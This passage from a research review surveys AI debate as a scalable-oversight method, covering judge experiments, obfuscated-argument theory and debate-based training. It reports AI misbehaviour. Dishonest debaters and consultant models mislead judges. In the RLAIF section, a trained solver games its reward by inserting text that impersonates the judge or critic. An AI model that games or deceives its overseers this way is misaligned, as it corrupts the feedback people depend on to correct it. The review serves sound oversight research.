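| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Nothing | Consultancy | +10 points |
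| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Nothing | Consultancy | −2 points |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Nothing | Consultancy | +10 points |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Nothing | Consultancy | +22 points |

In the first row, arguments had to help a judge do better than they would by reading relevant passages alone. In the other rows, two opposing experts had to help the judge more than a single expert who was wrong half the time, and the judge had no other source. The second test is easier, so debate could pass it and still fail the first.

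The studies also differed in the debaters' skill, the length of the debates and whether the judge could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found that people who read a finished transcript were as accurate as people who could question the debaters. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, which counts against the idea that the early studies failed mainly because their debates were too short, although human judges might respond differently. Skill probably did matter, as the contrast between GPT-4 and the student debaters suggests.

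Khan and colleagues tested how much the certified quotations contributed to accuracy by showing a GPT-4-Turbo judge only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because free text helped the liar more than the honest debater. Two years earlier, the 90-second judges had also done better with snippets alone than with snippets and arguments. For questions about stories, then, the useful information comes largely from the quotations. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find such debates more natural to read, and they did not report a quotations-only test with human judges.

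Consultants could also quote the story, so quotations alone cannot explain why debate beat consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a human consultant supplied 402 characters of new quotation per round, while two debaters together supplied 362. The important difference is that a lone liar can leave out the passage that settles the question, whereas a liar in a debate faces an opponent who has read the same story and wants the judge to see that passage. This benefit is narrower than the one the theorem describes, where the opponent follows a chain of claims down to a single false step. It also depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Without certified quotations, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge could not tell.

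### How weak a baseline consultancy is

Consultancy is an easy standard to beat. Someone who trusts every consultant is right half the time, because the experimenters make half the consultants lie. Real assistants are right more often than that. If a model answered 95% of some set of questions correctly, a judge would do better by accepting its answers than by holding debates that led to the truth 88% of the time. Consultancy still has some use as a comparison, since a worst-case method has to cope with a system that lies. But beating it does not show whether debate improves on ordinary use of a mostly reliable model.

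Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compared a simple method related to debate with that more realistic alternative in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that answered three of the four correctly, and they knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half first read model-written arguments for both possible answers.

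The two-sided arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%, slightly better than people working with it. Participants deferred heavily to the model, raising the probability they gave its answer from 53% to 81% on average. Those who had read both arguments moved towards its answer less, and were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. The arguments therefore seem to have made people less deferential, which helps when the model is wrong but presumably lowers accuracy when it is right. That would explain why average accuracy hardly changed.

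Oversight exists to catch the model's mistakes, so this finding is more encouraging for debate than the overall result. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the experiment included no rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues also found that people who had seen both arguments had less accurate confidence.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The QuALITY experiments could not measure belief bias, one of the main worries Irving and colleagues had listed, because the stories are fiction and judges have no views about them. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%.

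In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do have views. They recruited 34 judges who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, and collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies on factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the experts and could cite reference sources. Judges recorded an answer beforehand and again after three rounds.

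| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's lead over consultancy was largest among mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, and that the 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. But debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The leads differ because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and did not do the same to the sceptics. The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 was a poor guide to which claims they would get wrong, and the study is a milder test of bias than the labels "mainstream" and "sceptic" suggest.

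Confidence in the particular claim is a more direct measure. Debate corrected 61.5% of the judges who were wrong but unsure, but only 33.3% of those who were wrong and confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident group, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. Debate was more clearly useful for protecting judges who were already right. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges who started out right ended up wrong about half the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood.

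The most recent study removed the information asymmetry created by hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments that it simply knew more about than the judges did. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to hold a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The debate then addressed a more specific question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. They analysed 507 human judgments over five experiments. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could apply lessons from an earlier one.

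Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. After a consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The result is important because the gap between debater and judge was closer to the one debate's inventors had in mind. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the debate group happened to start below 50% and would have gained almost nine points if the debate had only led people to guess again at random. The final 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues tested whether the correction carried over to a related question that the debate had not covered, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

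Combining judges worked better. Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as a remedy for bias, and when Carro and colleagues regrouped individual judgments into small panels, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. People were no more accurate after discussing the debate with one another (62.2%) than before the discussion (63.0%). Individual confidence also helped predict accuracy. Three quarters of the judgments made with at least 85% confidence were correct, although these made up only 28% of the total.

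The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title contrasts people with "weaker" models, where "weaker" refers to how much each improved. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate after a debate than the human judges. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. The researchers also instructed some models to hold false beliefs, which debate corrected in only some of them. An instructed belief may work differently from one a person actually holds, so these results are weak evidence about bias in either human or model judges.

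### Whether true claims are easier to argue for

All these experiments depend on the honest side having some advantage. That advantage might come from the opponent's rebuttals and evidence, or true claims might be easier to argue for even without an opponent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then spent up to five minutes talking to an adviser who argued for an assigned answer.

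In one experiment, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, and always disagreed with the listener on the final question. Human advisers persuaded listeners 65% of the time when the adviser's answer was true and 33% of the time when it was false. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 was more persuasive than people in both cases, especially when its answer was false. The smaller gap between true and false answers for GPT-5 could also be due to chance, so the data do not establish that truth helps models less than it helps people.

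The advantage of true claims over false ones depended heavily on how confident the listener was. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations with models from all four of their experiments, leaving out those where the adviser's record could skew the comparison. Listeners who were 50% confident in their original answer were about as easy to mislead as to correct, with a true claim only about one percentage point more likely to succeed than a false one. For listeners who were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points. Nearly all of it came from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it.

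This setup resembles consultancy more than debate, since nobody rebutted the adviser, and it suggests why a lone expert is a poor guide on difficult questions. Truth had almost no persuasive advantage of its own when people were undecided, as the judges of the QuALITY debates were at the start. Those judges' high accuracy must therefore have come mostly from the evidence and the opposing debater. Judges of systems more capable than themselves will often be undecided too.

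People also failed to learn from experience unless someone told them the correct answers. In the experiment without feedback, an adviser who had argued for four false answers in a row persuaded people on the fifth question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one who had been right every time. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every session, which may have helped them learn whom to trust. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after the training phase and still saw an advantage for debate, so feedback is not essential to it.

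Some of the honest side's success in earlier debates may have come from dishonest debaters conceding. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, which is partly why the researchers chose plausible wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 still conceded occasionally, most often when its assigned answer was false and the listener disagreed. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most concessions. A debate experiment from 2023 or 2024 may therefore overstate how well honesty would do against a current model that keeps arguing.

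## Obfuscated arguments and the repaired theorems

The reading-comprehension studies fixed the rules of debate and measured how often judges were right. In OpenAI's 2019 physics debates, Barnes and colleagues instead held a debate, looked for the trick that had let the dishonest side win, changed the rules to stop it and tried again. They hoped to end up with rules that even the most devious liar could not exploit, or else with a clear reason why debate cannot settle some questions. By the end of 2020 they had found such a reason. The theorems had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error in an argument, but real debaters often cannot.

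### Physics puzzles and rule changes

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. Two people who understood the answer debated before a judge who did not. One argued honestly and the other argued for a worse answer. The target was for the judge to reach the correct verdict in more than 90% of debates, after spending at most ten minutes with the transcript. Barnes and colleagues set the target this high because honesty should have a large, systematic advantage if the theory is right.

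At first, debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and online workers judged the transcripts. The researchers worried that these workers were careless, so they switched to clever, motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, claimed not to understand them or answered with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections were still open. Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to approach the problem, because they could break it down misleadingly and then say only true things.

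The researchers dealt with evasion by giving debates a recursive structure. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to the opponent's claims. The next round covers only one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so debaters no longer gain by changing the subject.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the other tricks and their remedies. Short claims are easy to reinterpret later, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, which means questioning earlier copies of a debater. A person can't be copied, so one solution was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. True but misleading claims left the honest debater with nothing to dispute, so the researchers added a question to each round about which answer its claims supported. Dishonest debaters could also stall by returning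 to the same question forever, until the researchers made debaters give up part of their score to choose the next topic.

Debates about uncertain claims needed a new scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best expected score by stating their real probabilities. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.03 bits more than the honest one when the claim is true but 7.6 bits less when it is false, which averages to about 0.12 bits less.

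### An error that neither side can find

None of these rules helps when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but does not know where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the debate is about whether it is prime. Bob, who is honest, runs a standard test that quickly shows it is not, without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. A slightly tidied version of her argument goes like this:

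1. If the number were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root.
2. Alice splits the range from 2 to the square root at a point X, chosen so that a factor would be about equally likely to lie on either side.
3. She claims that there is no factor below X and none above it.
4. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. He has to guess.
5. Alice splits the half he disputes in the same way. After ten splits, the chance that the disputed range contains the factor is about one in a thousand.

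If Bob could always tell which half to dispute, he would find the factor in about a thousand rounds, but no known method finds factors of such numbers efficiently. Bob won the earlier dispute about how many primes lie below 32 because he knew the true count in every range. Here neither he nor Alice has that knowledge.

The judge ends up with a narrow claim that Alice calls true and Bob can only say has a small chance of being false. Bob's proof that the primality test works has many steps, and Alice can likewise insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, but so is nearly every step in Alice's. To tell the two arguments apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that the debate would serve no purpose.

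Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They do not think factoring would defeat debate, because Bob could explain that an error in his proof would be far easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because for every physics question they had studied, it seemed possible to build a false argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

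They also give a recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has even odds of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend each of these statements in the same way. The recipe is easy to check in formal logic, where a debater defends a false statement F by choosing a statement A with even odds of being true and claiming both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the error is in "A", and if A is true, the error is in "A implies F". After k rounds of splitting there are 2ᵏ claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

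Judges can't identify obfuscated arguments by their length, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments about physics, and each sketch had around 30 statements but covered less than half of the argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

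A reader of their post suggested holding a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. An expert might well sense that it is, but only through an intuition for physics built by solving many problems, which is hard to convey to a judge. It is also unclear how well hidden the errors in the physics arguments were, because nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for them.

### What limited debaters can establish

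Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin–Arthur). MA is like NP, except that the polynomial-time checker may use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. Every correct "yes" answer has a short proof that the checker accepts with high probability, and the checker rejects any supposed proof of a wrong "yes" with high probability. Complexity theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP, the classes in the earlier theorems.

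The earlier theorems allow arguments with exponentially many steps, because an all-powerful opponent would find any error. A limited opponent cannot search that far, so an argument that survives the debate may still be wrong. The judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find an error if there were one. Such an argument is either short or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps fail. But if the debaters have enough compute to check that many steps, they could write out the argument and run a checker over it. MA is the class of problems that can be solved this way, with a written proof and a fast randomised checker.

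This is a serious loss because experts know more than they can prove to others. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they could not write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson can check. They also believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate.

### Writing the argument out in full

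Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, is designed to work within this limit. Alice writes out every step of her argument, including each step that appeals to human judgement. An honest Bob goes through the same steps and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Both the judge and the honest debater need only polynomial time, even if the dishonest debater has far more. Alice cannot hide an error, because Bob has time to check everything she has written.

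The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that writes software. It would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. Recursive debate was attractive because it examines only a small part of such an argument.

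### Probabilities instead of a located error

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and in the last round a human judges it. If Alice named the right direction, she gains in proportion to how far off Bob's probability was. If she named the wrong one, she loses. Earlier rounds use the same rule to check that Bob's successive estimates are consistent.

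Suppose Alice's claim depends on two sub-claims that must both be true, and a human will judge whichever one she picks. If her argument is obfuscated, one sub-claim is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 50% chance but says they are never true together, so he correctly puts the chance of the main claim at zero. Alice picks a sub-claim and says 50% is too low. She gains 0.5 if it is true and loses 0.5 if it is false, and since these are equally likely, she gains nothing on average.

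Now suppose both sub-claims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob lies by giving the same probabilities as before. Alice again says that 50% is too low, and this time she is certain to gain 0.5. Bob was entirely wrong about the main claim but only half wrong about each sub-claim, so she can punish only half his error. With q sub-claims that must all be true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice then gains only 1/q. If he does this at each of d levels, her advantage shrinks to the order of 1/qᵈ, which is too small to train on.

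The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors coincide. The smaller ρ is, the more robust the argument:

| How the conclusion depends on the sub-claims | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two is enough, and both are true | Both being false | 1 |
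| Both of two must be true | Either being false | 2 |
| A majority of 99 must be true, and 66 are | 17 of the 66 being false | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 must be true, and 50 are | Any of the 50 being false | 50 |
| All 99 must be true | Any being false | 99 |

An argument fails the assumption if a single error can overturn it, as in a long mathematical proof or a majority of one. An argument that rests on many pieces of evidence passes if it has some margin for error. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 is unstable because both halves of every range must be free of factors. A step-by-step proof that Bob's primality test works is also unstable.

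When arguments are unstable, the protocol is less useful but still safe. An honest Bob can still defeat unstable false arguments, but the protocol cannot distinguish them from unstable true ones, so the true ones lose too. Alice can choose which argument to use, so she needs only one stable argument for her claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might support mathematical sub-claims with computer-checked proofs and use debate only for sub-claims that depend on fuzzier evidence.

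The guarantee is also weaker than the original theorem's. It holds on average over a set of questions, so a few answers may still be wrong. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and is not much larger than Alice, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The main theorem in the first version of the paper had an error caused by the way the paper defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected text appeared in July 2026.

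### Rejecting fragile arguments outright

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer for each sub-claim. If her argument has a ρ above an agreed limit, Bob shows this and she loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with weights he can calculate from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

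Suppose Alice claims that a method is sound because two thirds of the papers in a field support it. If at most half of them do, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she listed as supporting the method. If Bob picks one of those listed papers at random, he therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. He does not need to know which papers she lied about, so obfuscation does not help her.

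A single debate over d levels catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least one in 64, so about 290 repetitions are enough to catch a false answer 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking every claim at the bottom of a three-level argument would take almost a million judgements.

This restores a worst-case guarantee, because it holds for each question separately. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. An honest Alice still needs a stable argument and must be able to answer every sub-claim in it.

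Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To reach a reliable verdict, Bob and the judge must together consult human judgement on the order of ρᵈ times. The exclusion of fragile arguments therefore applies to protocols of this kind in general. Covering those arguments would require some structure in human judgement that debaters could exploit, or a way to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

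### How little the judge has to read

Work on debate query complexity, the number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict, is more encouraging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) put this number at around 20 for a million-bit question and explain why it cannot be much lower. Each bit the judge reads can affect which bit they read next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits per debate can read at most 2^ℓ − 1 different bits across all possible debates, or about a million for ℓ = 20. If the question has more bits than that, the judge never reads some of them in any debate, even though any one of them might change the answer. Letting the judge choose bits at random reduces the number needed by about three at most.

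The paper also proves that debate can decide exactly the same problems as before when the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to log n. This bound covers only the judge's reading. Bob must still find the faulty step before he can point to it, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds for debaters with limited computing power, and whether it holds for debates between language models.

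### Judges who are wrong in the same way

All of these theorems assume that a human correctly judges the small question that ends the debate. If people make only random mistakes, asking several times helps. But if they are consistently wrong about some questions, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards one of them.

Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may overrule the human answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. With all-powerful debaters, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive that many errors wherever they fell.

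The difficulty is deciding which questions ε should be measured on. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. This is the problem of the million decisions again, except that an opponent chooses where the errors matter. Measuring ε on the unusual questions that debaters reach would avoid this, but a commenter on the post asked how that could be done when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time could give better answers to some of the questions.

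Juries are another possible remedy. In theoretical work from 2026 that Carro and colleagues summarise, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Diversity matters because a majority vote corrects only errors that jurors do not share. If seven jurors are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time when they err independently, but only 60% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of language-model juries, finds a similar limit for numerical scores. One corrupted juror can distort a simple average by any amount, while a more robust average tolerates corruption in up to half the jury.

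Carro and colleagues tested this with language models instructed to hold true or false beliefs. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their answer during discussion 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion there favoured the truth. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

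### What experiments on models have covered

Experiments have tested some of the conditions that debate depends on, but not the main assumptions of the repaired theorems. One condition is that a debater can recognise errors better than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), and Carro and colleagues report that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. In mathematics training experiments, such as those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models learned to exploit a model judge's errors, but did so less when trained through debate.

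Stability remains untested. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say researchers still need to learn when the arguments in real, messy debates are stable, and neither their paper nor the one by Li and colleagues includes an experiment. It is also unknown whether training would produce an estimator whose probabilities are as good as the proof requires. The original evidence for obfuscated arguments came from a handful of people arguing about physics, and a reply to a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post raised the possibility that AI systems would be better than people at building such arguments.

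## Debate with model judges and as a training method

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but the experiments with human judges tested only whether a debate helps someone find the right answer. Debate could do that and still fail as a training method, because a judge who does well with debaters who haven't been trained to win may do badly once the debaters have learned through training which arguments that judge falls for. Training might also improve a model's answers even if the judge still gets many debates wrong. Researchers have now used language models to test both whether debate helps the judge and whether it works as training, usually with a weaker model as the judge instead of a human.

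### Weak models judging stronger ones

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test, which used nine sets of two-choice questions. The large language model (LLM) Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, judges saw everything the debaters saw, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was its lower ability.

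Debate beat consultancy on every set. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a harder baseline, the judge answering alone. Debate beat this baseline when an article was hidden from the judge, but it did not beat letting the judge read the article. When no information was hidden, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. This fits the earlier evidence that judges of story questions benefited mainly from the debaters' quotations.

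In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant would. It convinced judges just as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right, so developers who trained on those verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges were slightly less accurate if the choice was right but much more accurate if it was wrong. This is stronger evidence for training with debate than debate's win over ordinary consultancy, because the first debater was not forced to lie.

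Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers mostly train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. Later models have still had trouble judging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of debates between two strong models, using expert-level questions on which the strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance.

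Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the strong models tried to resolve the disagreement together and could change their minds. But working together removes the protection an opponent is supposed to provide, because a judge who accepts whatever the two models agree on will also accept their shared mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are sincerely looking for the answer.

### When a critic is useful

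*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, gives a more detailed account of when debate works without hidden information. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic can agree or disagree with the solution, so neither side has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

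Accuracy would be misleading here. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
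|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers correct verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges worked through the problem and tested the critic's objection. In the other two, they tended to summarise the critic's text. The critic could also add little in those two pairings, because it was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that debate needs both a critic that classifies solutions better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims.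 Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data cannot show whether either alone would be enough. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

Whether debate works depends on how much better the critic is than the judge, since a judge gains nothing from a second opinion that is no better than its own. It is not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. Every debater was, including those in the pairings where debate failed, with success rates of 60–74% when solving problems and 76–91% when checking solutions.

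Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Approving wrong solutions is the more important error to reduce in training because it teaches the model to produce more like them.

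Rebuttals contributed almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the whole debate 94–99% of the time. A critic could often name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it immediately. These tasks therefore test whether criticism helps, but hardly test the step-by-step narrowing that the theorems depend on.

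*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helps only when the judge is above some capability threshold. This fits the results of Carro and colleagues, whose three smallest model judges became less accurate after debates. The threshold also limits what debate can do for weak overseers, since a judge must be able to check the critic's objection.

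### Training debaters by self-play

The second test requires training models on the verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did this with the hidden-story questions from the human experiments. They first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Without this training, the judge gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

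The debaters then trained by debating copies of themselves. This raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. This was evidence that debate could still help a judge after some training to win. But the experimenters still assigned each debater an answer, and half of those answers were wrong, so the experiment measured the judge's accuracy and not whether a model trained this way would give truer answers if it could choose them.

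### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, answers that question for mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF but with a model in place of the human raters. The setup is simple:

1. Alice writes a solution to a competition-style problem.
2. Bob reads it and writes a short critique.
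3. A weaker model reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Alice and Bob are the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions, so training updates both at once. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not update during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon overtook it, so a weaker system was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

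The researchers knew the right answers but, when training with debate, used them only to measure progress. They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, Alice wrote solutions for the same judge without a critic. In the other, an automatic checker rewarded Alice for matching the known answer. This gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

Without a critic, Alice soon learned judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or from Bob, who did not take part in this version. About 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

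This did not happen when Bob was present. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers stayed stable for much longer than in the runs without a critic. Alice's accuracy reached a plateau and stayed there.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain is small, and the researchers consider the stability more important. On tasks without an answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they would not know when to stop training. The stopping point matters less if accuracy stays at its peak.

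The evidence comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with known answers. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but notes that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Debate also trained more slowly, with a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch used to train Alice to solve problems. Slower learning might therefore explain some of the delay in judge hacking, but it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

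Other attempts to protect the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, hacking began sooner. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic, which suggests that Bob has to adapt to her. However, the paper cites contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues, who selected the best of many attempts as a substitute for training and found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little.

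### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards lengthy arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy also collapsed. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her reward no longer depends much on solving the problem, so she can learn little from it.

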